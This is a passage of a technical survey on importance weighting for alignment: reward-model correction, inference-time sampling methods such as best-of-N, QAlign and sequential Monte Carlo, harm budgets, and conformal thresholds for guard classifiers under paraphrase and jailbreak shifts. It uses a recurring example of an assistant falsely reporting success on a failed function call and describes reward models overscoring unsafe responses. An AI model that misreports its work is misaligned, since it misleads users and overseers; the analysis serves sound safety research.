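The excess loss is how much higher the weighted reward model's loss is than that of the best possible reward model, measured on the current model's responses. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the family of reward models can fit random noise in N examples. It typically shrinks as 1/√N, so N must grow with W² to keep the bound fixed. Long responses can produce extreme weights, and the bound then guarantees very little.

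The language-model experiments therefore flatten the weights with an exponent of 0.001. They also retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, instead of after every update. A large reward model stands in for human judgement: it labels the training pairs and then measures how often each trained model's response beats a reference response. The comparison is with DPO and with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method:

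| Task | Language model | DPO | PPO | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

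The last column is for three rounds of training. The largest model used GRPO, a variant of PPO. The gains over PPO are large for summarisation and about three points for the chatbot. Only the first row averages several runs.

The weights may account for little of this improvement. An exponent of 0.001 turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so the reward model is retrained on almost the same data distribution. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference, by moving the reference forward after each round. In a single-run comparison on summarisation, PPO won 59.6% of the time, and PPO with the moving reference but the original reward model won 67.5%. The full method won 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came from the moving reference. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no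 clear trend, so the results don't show that stronger weighting helped.

A toy problem provides better evidence for the weights. Each "response" is a point in two dimensions, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues didn't flatten the weights in this experiment. Retraining the reward model with them led to a nearly optimal result in three rounds, while standard training stalled. The problem suited importance weighting, because the reward model was too simple to fit the whole reward function and the responses were too simple to produce extreme weights.

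### Reweighting the heads of a reward model

HyRe, short for hypothesis reweighting, changes a reward model at inference time without retraining it. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train one network with 100 small output layers, or heads, that each produce a score. All the heads fit the same training data, but a fixed random component in each makes them differ on other inputs. The heads add only 0.03% to the parameter count of a two-billion-parameter model.

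To adapt the reward model, an operator collects a few labelled examples from the target distribution and counts each head's errors on them. Head k gets the weight

w_k = exp(−errors_k) / Σ_j exp(−errors_j),

and the final score is the weighted average of the heads' scores. If one head gets all of five examples right and another gets three right, the first counts e², or 7.4, times as much.

HyRe's weights apply to competing interpretations of the training data, not to inputs or responses, so they are not density ratios. HyRe therefore needs correct labels from the target, which reweighting under covariate shift doesn't need. It also needs heads that disagree in useful ways. The labels let it adapt when the right answers change, for example when a new group of users has different preferences.

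On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the accuracy results were:

| Reward model | Original | Heads weighted equally | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

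One label per component dataset of the benchmark made the smaller model worse, and ten per dataset improved on the original by about one point. On the safety questions, ten labels per dataset raised the smaller model's accuracy from 87.4% with equal weights to 92.4%. The original model had already scored 92.2%, so much of the gain on safety only recovered accuracy lost by adding the heads.

HyRe can also make a reward model worse at what it did before, though less so than fine-tuning. In another test, Lee and colleagues used HyRe to adapt a reward model to judgements of harmlessness. Its accuracy on harmlessness rose from 50.9% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 66.3% to 64.2%. Fine-tuning on harmlessness data achieved 73.3% on harmlessness but only 32.1% on helpfulness. Fine-tuning would therefore be better for an operator who has the resources for it and cares about only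 one kind of judgement.

HyRe did no better than equal weights on four datasets with other kinds of shift, including one of online comments and one of wildlife photographs. Lee and colleagues suggest that no combination of the heads may be able to produce the right behaviour on these datasets. This is the support condition applied to heads instead of inputs. If the training data contained only successful function calls, all 100 heads may score a false report of success above an honest report of failure. Ten labelled examples of failed calls would then reveal the problem, since every head would get them wrong, but the heads would keep equal weights and the scores would not change.

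## Reweighting responses during generation

A reward model affects users only when a system uses its scores to choose what to return. The methods below do this at test time by weighting different responses to the same prompt differently, without changing the language model's parameters.

### The reward-tilted target

The weights depend on which distribution over responses the operator wants. Most methods derive it from a trade-off between scoring well and staying close to what the model would normally write. Let π(y|x) be the model's distribution over responses to a prompt x, and r(x, y) the reward. The target q maximises

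E_q[r(x, y)] − β · KL(q‖π),

where the positive constant β sets the price of moving away from the model. To solve this, define

q*(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Substituting log π = log q* − r/β + log Z into the objective turns it into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(q‖q*).

Only the second term depends on q, and it is largest when q equals q*. The best target is therefore q*, the reward-tilted distribution. Its density ratio to the model is exp(r/β)/Z(x). Since Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, the system can drop it and weight each response by exp(r/β).

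In the failed function call example, the operator wants to raise the probability of an honest report from 0.3 to 0.9. This multiplies the odds of honesty by 21, so at β = 1 the honest report's reward must exceed the false report's by log 21, or about 3. A gap of 1 would raise the probability of an honest report only to 0.54.

Tilting can therefore preserve much of a model's bias even if the reward model is right. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the user values these at 1 and 2, tilting by those values with β = 1 still produces the slanted answer 77% of the time. Scores of 0 and 3 would reduce this to 31%. They prove that if scores must lie between 0 and some limit B, the best scores for the user are B for every response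 whose value is above a prompt-dependent threshold and 0 for every response below it. Exaggerating the scores this way also magnifies any errors in them.

### Importance resampling and best-of-N

Importance resampling, also called soft best-of-N, approximates the target in three steps:

1. Draw N responses from the model.
2. Score each with the reward model.
3. Return one at random, choosing response i with probability exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

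Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, cite a theorem that the KL divergence between the target distribution and this procedure's output distribution shrinks as 1/N. They also use a small set of examples with correct scores to choose the reward model's weight. A misleading reward model can then get a small or even negative weight, if the examples resemble the deployment prompts.

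Best-of-N simplifies the third step by returning the response with the highest reward. For a fixed set of draws, resampling does the same as β approaches 0.

Suppose four responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 6:

| Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Chance of return | Weight, β = 4 | Chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% | 1 | 12% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% | 1.3 | 15% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% | 1.6 | 20% |
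| 6 | 403 | 97% | 4.5 | 53% |

At β = 1, the effective sample size of the four responses is 1.06, so a single score determines the output. If the prompt is unlike the reward model's training data, the last response might have deserved a reward of 1, not 6. With the right score, its chance of being returned would be 20% instead of 97%. An error of 5 multiplies the weight by e⁵, about 148, at β = 1, but only by 3.5 at β = 4. A larger β reduces the effect of scoring errors, but it also weakens the correction when the scores are right.

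The other problem is that the draws may not include a good response. If 1% of the model's responses to a prompt are safe, 16 draws contain a safe one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%. Raising that probability to 99% takes 459 draws. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original model is at most log N. This is consistent with the exp(KL) theorem's estimate of the samples needed.

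Choosing N also amounts to choosing β. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that if the rewards of a model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, best-of-N roughly matches a tilted target whose β falls as N grows. By the paper's formula, β is about 0.62σ for 16 draws and 0.32σ for 1,024. As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches a fixed target, but best-of-N keeps moving towards the responses the reward model scores highest.

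### When more draws make the result worse

Suppose that 1% of responses to a prompt are safe, and that another 0.1% are unsafe but get a higher reward than any safe response. The rest get low rewards. Best-of-N returns a safe response only if the draws include a safe one and none of the overscored ones, which has probability

0.999^N − 0.989^N.

| Draws, N | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
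| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 239 | 72% |
| 459 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

The best N depends on the prompt. If the reward model overscores 0.1% of the responses to familiar prompts, the best N is 239. If it overscores 1% of the responses to an unfamiliar prompt, the best N is 69, which gives a 25% chance of a safe response. An operator who kept N at 239 for that prompt would have only an 8% chance.

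Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem in general. They compare a method's average true reward with that of some better distribution q, and relate the shortfall to two quantities. The first is the coverage coefficient,

C(x) = E_q[q(y|x)/π(y|x)],

which is the mean squared weight from the formula for effective sample size. If q always gives a safe response and 1% of the model's responses are safe, C is 100. The second is ε²(x), the reward model's mean squared error on the model's own responses to the prompt.

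Their lower bound applies to every method that works by drawing responses from the model and scoring them. For any such method and any coverage coefficient of at least 16 that the model allows, there is a task on which

shortfall ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

In the example, let the true reward be 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones. Suppose the reward model gives 0.8 to safe responses, 1 to the overscored unsafe ones and 0 to the rest. Then ε² is 0.01 × 0.2² + 0.001 × 1² = 0.0014, and the bound is 0.094. For some task with this coverage and error, no amount of sampling brings the rate of safe responses within nine percentage points of 100%.

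Because ε² is specific to each prompt, a reward model can be accurate on average and still have a large error on an unfamiliar prompt. Drawing more responses can't remove the resulting loss. Only a more accurate reward model, or a language model that gives good responses more often, can lower the bound.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²),

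where R is the largest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because the draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises, because they are also more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. Even with the best N, the guarantee shrinks only as ε^(2/3). Making the reward model eight times as accurate therefore cuts it by a factor of about four, while the lower bound falls by a factor of eight. Huang and colleagues also show that best-of-N can't do better than this in general. It can come close to the lower bound if q makes no single response vastly likelier than the model does, but the operator still has to find the right N.

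### InferenceTimePessimism

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises the chi-squared divergence from the model instead of the KL divergence. The solution is

q(y|x) = π(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weights now grow in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the λ for which their average weight is 1.
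2. Go through a second set of N draws one at a time, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − λ)/β.
3. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one more draw from the model.

In the example, β = 0.009 gives λ = 0, so the algorithm accepts all of the overscored responses, 80% of the safe ones, and no others. The first accepted response is safe with probability 0.008/0.009, or 89%. Best-of-N reaches at most 72%, and exponential weights reach about 60% with the best choice of β. Allowing more draws doesn't make a safe result less likely, because the algorithm stops at the first accepted response instead of searching for a higher score.

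The choice of β still matters. At β = 0.05, only 17% of responses are safe, because most of the weight stays on the model's usual unsafe ones. At β = 0.0002, none are safe, because all the weight goes to the overscored responses.

Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Setting β to ε/√C makes this match the lower bound up to a constant factor. An operator rarely knows ε or C exactly, but the guarantee for a given β still holds as N grows. Rejection sampling with the linear weights also takes less computation, needing about R/β draws compared with exp(R/β) for the reward-tilted target.

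They tested both methods on questions with right and wrong answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unassisted model, for Phi-3-Mini, a small open-weight model, with up to 8,192 draws:

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
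|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N gave lower average accuracy than no selection on two of the three tasks. InferenceTimePessimism mostly avoided this loss. It had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method. On MATH, replacing OASST with LLAMA-RM raised the gain from about 3% to about 42% with either method.

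### QAlign

QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith propose, keeps the exponential target but samples from it differently. It repeatedly revises one response instead of drawing many separate ones:

1. Draw a response from the model.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep the text before that position, and let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · length_old/length_new). Otherwise keep the old one.
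4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, recording the current version each time.

If the new version has the same length and a reward 1 lower, QAlign accepts it with probability 37% at β = 1. This acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. The model's probabilities cancel out of the rule because the model also writes the proposed endings, so QAlign works with models that return text but not probabilities. Its revisions have to run one after another, while best-of-N can generate all its draws in parallel.

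For questions with a definite answer, QAlign returns the most common answer among the recorded versions. For open-ended text, it returns the version that overlaps most with the others. Unless the tilt is strong enough to make similar responses common, one response that is scored too highly therefore has less influence than in best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring response.

Faria and Smith compared methods on five benchmarks, with 1,024 responses per question from an eight-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, before preference training:

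| Method | Average accuracy | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5% | 59.3% |
| Majority vote | 62.3% | 72.6% |
| Vote weighted by exp(r/β) | 59.2% | 49.5% |
| QAlign | 67.1% | 75.4% |
| Majority vote after DPO training | 65.6% | 76.2% |

The weighted vote is ordinary self-normalised importance weighting. It averages lower than the unweighted vote only because of instruction following, the one open-ended benchmark. On the other four, weighting raises the average by about two points. QAlign uses the same reward model and the same kind of target, so its advantage must come from how it samples responses. The weighted vote draws each response independently from the original model, whereas QAlign can keep a good opening and generate new continuations from it.

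To test the effect of a shift in the questions, they also trained a reward model on GSM8K-style problems and used it on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in those problems and adds irrelevant clauses. Best-of-N and the weighted vote lost more accuracy than the plain majority vote, which doesn't use the reward model. With enough computation, QAlign matched the plain vote, but the reward model was less reliable on these problems and gave QAlign little of the advantage it had on the original ones.

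### Sequential Monte Carlo for text

Sequential Monte Carlo starts weighting while the model is still writing. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, describe a version for language models:

1. Start N partial responses, called particles, with equal weights.
2. Extend each by a block of tokens drawn from the model.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by a score for the text so far. To reach the reward-tilted target, the scores for a complete response must multiply to exp(r/β).
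4. If the effective sample size falls below a set threshold, draw N particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and make the weights equal again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete.

Resampling during generation can save a lot of computation. Suppose a safe response requires four good choices in a row, each with probability 0.3. Only 0.8% of complete responses are safe, so best-of-16 finds one 12% of the time. If a scorer can recognise a good choice as soon as the model makes it, 16 particles include at least one good choice at each stage with probability 99.7%. Resampling replaces the bad particles with copies of the good ones, so the chance of a safe response is about 99%. The saving disappears if safety depends on one unlikely choice at the start. If 1% of responses begin with a refusal and only those are safe, 16 particles include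 one only 15% of the time.

The method also depends on scoring unfinished text. An assistant's false and honest reports may both begin "I tried to add that to your list", and a scorer that rates confident openings highly could discard the honest version before it mentions the error. The ideal weight for a partial response is the average final weight across the model's possible continuations. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate this "lookahead" by generating a few continuations, but only when revising repeated particles with low rewards, to save computation. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method solved 87.8% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 78.4% of MATH500, outperforming a version of the model trained with GRPO.

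A further problem is that choosing one token at a time doesn't generally give the same result as weighting complete responses. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) trains a small model to supply the weights for a large one. At each step, the method draws several candidate tokens from the large model and picks one in proportion to the small model's probabilities, which avoids waiting for complete responses. Suppose both models give two first tokens equal probability, and the large model has only one continuation for each. If the small model gives these continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, weighting complete responses makes the first response nine times as likely as the second. Choosing token by token leaves them equally likely, because the weights are rescaled at each step.

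Resampling can also leave many copies of a few particles. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, reduce this problem by trying several extensions of each particle before choosing one. They steered a small language model towards toxic text. Its output was toxic 0.3% of the time without steering, 2.2% with best-of-N, 25% with ordinary sequential Monte Carlo and 40% with the best version of their method. These methods can therefore make rare behaviour common, whichever behaviour is rewarded. The effect weakened as the text got longer. In a separate comparison, the best version's rate fell from 68% for 50 tokens to 47% for 300, and the ordinary method's fell from 57% to 29%.

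Another option is to change the distribution being sampled. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Alignment of LLMs via Sampling-Based Optimal Control in pre-logit space*, add random noise to the model's internal representation just before its last layer. They weight each noise sample by the reward of the resulting response, shift the average of the noise towards the samples with higher rewards, and sample again. This achieved higher rewards than best-of-N with the same number of samples. However, a higher reward means a better response only if the reward model is right, so faster search doesn't solve the problem with unfamiliar prompts.

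### Adding a limit on harm

A single reward has to combine helpfulness and safety in advance. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a separate cost model c(x, y) for harm and require its average to stay at or below a budget τ. Their method, LARA, gives the target

q(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y))/β),

where λ is the price of harm in units of reward. If one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, the second scores higher once λ exceeds 2/3.

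LARA sets λ with importance weights:

1. Draw several responses to each of a set of calibration prompts, and score their rewards and costs.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β) and compute the weighted average cost.
3. Raise λ if this average is above τ and lower it if it is below. The average cost under the target never rises with λ, so a binary search finds the right value.
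4. In deployment, use r − λc as the score in best-of-N or another method.

QAlign changes how a system samples from a tilted target, while LARA changes the score that defines the target, so an operator could use them together. Strictly, LARA's budget applies to the tilted distribution, which best-of-N only approximates. The budget also limits average harm across prompts, so individual prompts can exceed it. If 95% of prompts have a harm score of −1 and 5% have a score of 10, the average is −0.45, which meets a budget of 0.

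Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B with BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. For best-of-N, values of λ below the calibrated one violated the budget, and values above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with LARA gave Llama the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods, based on scores from existing reward and cost models. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which also changes the model's parameters, did better overall.

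GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave similar ratings whether λ was zero, calibrated or too large. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the similar ratings could also mean that much of the improvement is specific to one kind of scorer.

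These experiments provide little evidence about unfamiliar harmful prompts, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails and took the main test prompts from the same dataset. The closest comparison in this group of studies is the shift from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic, which concerns mathematics. Chittepu and colleagues warn that λ may be wrong if deployment prompts differ from the calibration prompts. They suggest repeating the calibration on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values of λ, but they don't analyse how well this works. Resampling would not help if the cost model is wrong. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1, a harmful response whose cost is 5 too low gets 20 times the weight it should, and raising λ makes the error larger.

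### Staying close to a model known to be safe

*Conformal Policy Control* limits harm without relying on a reward model's scores in deployment. It starts from a safe model π₀, whose average loss on the operator's prompts is at most a tolerance α, and a newer model π₁ that may be more useful but less safe. It then samples from

π_b(y|x) ∝ min(π₁(y|x), b · π₀(y|x)),

where b caps the ratio between the two models. A very small cap gives the safe model and a very large one gives the new model. Suppose an assistant can respond to a failed function call by reporting the error, falsely reporting success, or reporting the error and offering a fix:

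| | Reports the error | False report | Reports and offers a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| New model | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Cap of 0.5 | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Cap of 2 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

For a tolerance of 5% false reports, the highest allowable cap is 2/3. In practice the operator has to find this cap using labelled responses from the safe model. For each cap, starting with the smallest, the method weights these responses by π_b/π₀ and averages their losses, including one imaginary response with the largest possible weight and loss to allow for the unseen next case. It selects the last cap before this average first exceeds α.

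If 1,000 labelled responses match the safe model's proportions, 20 are false reports. At a cap of 0.5, each false report has a weight of 2 and the weights of all the responses sum to 1,000. The imaginary response adds 2 to both totals, so the cautious estimate is (40 + 2)/1,002, or 4.2%. The procedure would set the cap at about 0.63. With only 100 labelled responses, the imaginary response has more effect on the estimate, and the cap falls to about 0.41.

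Rejection sampling then enforces the cap. The system draws a response from the safe model, accepts it with probability min(1, π₁/(b · π₀)), and draws again after each rejection. At a cap of 0.5, it accepts 44% of plain error reports and all other responses, so it needs two draws on average. For large caps, drawing from the new model and accepting with probability min(1, b · π₀/π₁) is more efficient.

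The guarantee is

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · s,

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration item is replaced. With α = 5%, B = 1 and s = 0.01, the limit is just under 6%. This result assumes exact weights. When the calibration data come from several earlier models, exact weights are too expensive to compute, so the experiments approximate them.

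In one set of experiments, a learner chose which data points to collect for three prediction tasks, and some choices broke a constraint. The method kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unconstrained learner. In another, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on protein design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better solutions than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The paper's medical question-answering experiment tested a related method that filters claims, not the cap, so the evidence for capping a chat model's responses is mostly theoretical.

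The guarantee also requires the distribution of prompts to stay the same. The full density ratio for a prompt and response is p(x)π_b(y|x) divided by p(x)π₀(y|x), and p(x) cancels only if calibration and deployment have the same mix of prompts. If the safe model has the failure rates from the English and Swahili example, it meets a 5% tolerance on the original mix but fails on 10.5% of prompts when the mix is even. Even the smallest cap can't reduce that rate, because it reproduces the safe model. Weighting the calibration prompts, as weighted conformal thresholds do for guard models, would reveal the problem but could not fix it, since the safe model no longer meets the tolerance.

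## Setting guard thresholds for shifted inputs

An operator can also leave the language model and the guard model unchanged and adjust only the score at which the system blocks a response or abstains. A threshold that suits one kind of input can be badly wrong for another. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a language model answers only if an uncertainty score is below a threshold meant to keep the error rate under 10%. With a new prompt template that asks for reasoning, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%. Setting a new threshold on labelled examples from that template reduced the error rate to 6.7%. A template that only made the wording more formal needed no new threshold.

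New labels are the most reliable way to correct a threshold after a shift, but operators often have only unlabelled inputs. Weighted conformal prediction uses those inputs to reweight the old labelled examples, then computes a new threshold from the reweighted examples.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of labels that contain the right label at a guaranteed rate. The split version, the most widely used, sets the threshold on labelled data that played no part in training. For a guard model it has four steps:

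1. Define the score of a label as 1 minus the guard's probability for that label, so that a high score means a poor fit.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of n labelled calibration exchanges.
3. Choose an error rate α and set the threshold at the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new exchange, form the set of all labels whose scores are at or below the threshold.

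The system returns the response if the set contains only "safe", blocks it if the set contains only "unsafe", and abstains if the set contains both labels or neither. With 99 calibration exchanges and α = 10%, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.40. If the guard gives a new exchange a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, the label "unsafe" scores 0.1 and "safe" scores 0.9, so the set contains only "unsafe" and the system blocks the response. If the probability is 0.5, both labels score 0.5, so the set is empty and the system abstains.

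If the new exchange comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, then

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The new exchange's correct-label score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among all the scores, so it is one of the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). The upper limit assumes no ties. The guarantee holds even if the guard's probabilities are random noise, but then most sets contain both labels and the system usually abstains.

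Coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct label, and the guarantee concerns its average over possible calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples, for which a 90% target typically gives true coverage between 88% and 92%. By the same formula, 50 examples give roughly 81% to 97%.

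Coverage is also an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that are always right for A and always wrong for B have 90% coverage. Similarly, if failed function calls make up a tenth of exchanges, a guard can mislabel all of them and still meet a 90% target. The problem is worse when harm is rare, because if one exchange in 1,000 is unsafe, a guard that labels every exchange safe has 99.9% coverage.

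The usual remedy is to calibrate each class separately. A threshold computed from unsafe exchanges alone ensures that the prediction set includes "unsafe" for at least 1 − α of unsafe exchanges, however rare they are. This also works for groups the system can recognise, such as languages, if each has enough labelled examples.

### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replace the ordinary quantile in step 3 with a weighted one. Calibration example i gets the share

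w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)),

where w is the density ratio and x is the new input. The new input also gets a share, w(x) divided by the same total, which the method places at an infinite score because the correct label is unknown. (*Conformal Policy Control* uses an imaginary worst-case response for the same reason.) The threshold is the smallest score at which the running total of shares reaches 1 − α.

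Suppose an operator wants to flag at least 70% of unsafe exchanges and has ten labelled ones, eight in English and two in Swahili. In deployment, 60% of unsafe exchanges are in Swahili. The weights are therefore 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for English and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for Swahili. For a new exchange in Swahili:

| Exchanges, in order of score | Score of "unsafe" | Weight of each | Running total | Running share |
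|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven English | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 27% |
| One Swahili | 0.40 | 3 | 6.5 | 50% |
| One English | 0.45 | 0.5 | 7 | 54% |
| One Swahili | 0.70 | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| The new exchange | Infinite | 3 | 13 | 100% |

Without weights, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.40, so the system flags exchanges with at least a 0.60 probability of being unsafe. With weights, the running share first reaches 70% at a score of 0.70, so the system flags exchanges with at least a 0.30 probability of being unsafe.

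If the operator wanted to flag 80% instead, the threshold for Swahili would be infinite and the system would flag every Swahili exchange, because the shares of the ten labelled exchanges add up to only 77%. This happens whenever the new input's own share exceeds α. With α = 10% and calibration weights that add up to 1,000, any input with a density ratio above about 111 gets an infinite threshold. An input of a kind missing from the calibration data has an infinite ratio, so with exact ratios the system would always abstain on it. Estimated ratios are finite and may be far too small, which removes this protection.

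The formal guarantee requires the true ratio, up to a constant factor, and calibration data whose support contains the deployment inputs. The distribution of labels given the input must also be unchanged. The guarantee still holds only on average over deployment inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method that guarantees coverage for every individual input must sometimes give infinitely wide prediction intervals.

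One test of the method used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features to predict the noise level, and simulated a shift by resampling the test data with known weights. At a target of 90%, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier. Coverage varied more between runs with weights than without, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size. But a safety classifier's embeddings can have thousands of features rather than five, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage requires a ratio that is known exactly or well approximated.

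### When the weights collapse in safety classifiers

Leong applied an adapted version of the method to four safety classifiers, with a coverage target of 90%. Logistic regression on each classifier's embeddings estimated the ratios, which Leong clipped to between 0.1 and 10. The calibration set had 300 prompts. Two of the shifts were to paraphrased harmful prompts and to jailbreak prompts from public collections. The table gives the coverage lost to each shift and the coverage that weighting regained, in percentage points, with the effective sample size (ESS):

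| Classifier | Paraphrases: lost | Regained | ESS | Jailbreaks: lost | Regained | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 51.5 | 39.0 | 46 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 88 |
| Text-Moderation | 51.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 300 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 72.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 300 |

The method failed for three of the four classifiers, even though each had the maximum ESS of 300 out of 300. The logistic regression separated the calibration prompts from the new ones perfectly, so every calibration prompt had an estimated ratio near zero. Clipping then raised all the ratios to 0.1, and these equal weights produced the maximum ESS but no correction.

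Part of the small gains in these rows comes from an implementation detail. Leong gave the new input a fixed weight of 1 instead of its own ratio. With 300 calibration weights of 0.1, the calibration weights sum to 30 and the total is 31. The threshold is the score at which the running sum of calibration weights reaches 0.9 × 31 = 27.9. Whatever the new prompts look like, this is the 93rd percentile of the calibration scores instead of the usual 90.3rd.

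Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with PCA stopped the weights from collapsing on the jailbreak prompts. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure the effect on coverage for the other shifts. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed at 128. Llama Guard's ESS at 32 dimensions was only about 20. With so few effective examples, true coverage could be anywhere from about 75% to 99%, even if the ratios were exact.

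As a control with no shift, Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's embeddings of ordinary prompts into two groups and ran the same estimator on them. The estimator classified the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on held-out data, and 30% of the weights were still at the floor. An operator can run this test before any shift occurs. If the weights are far from equal, the embeddings have too many dimensions for the amount of data.

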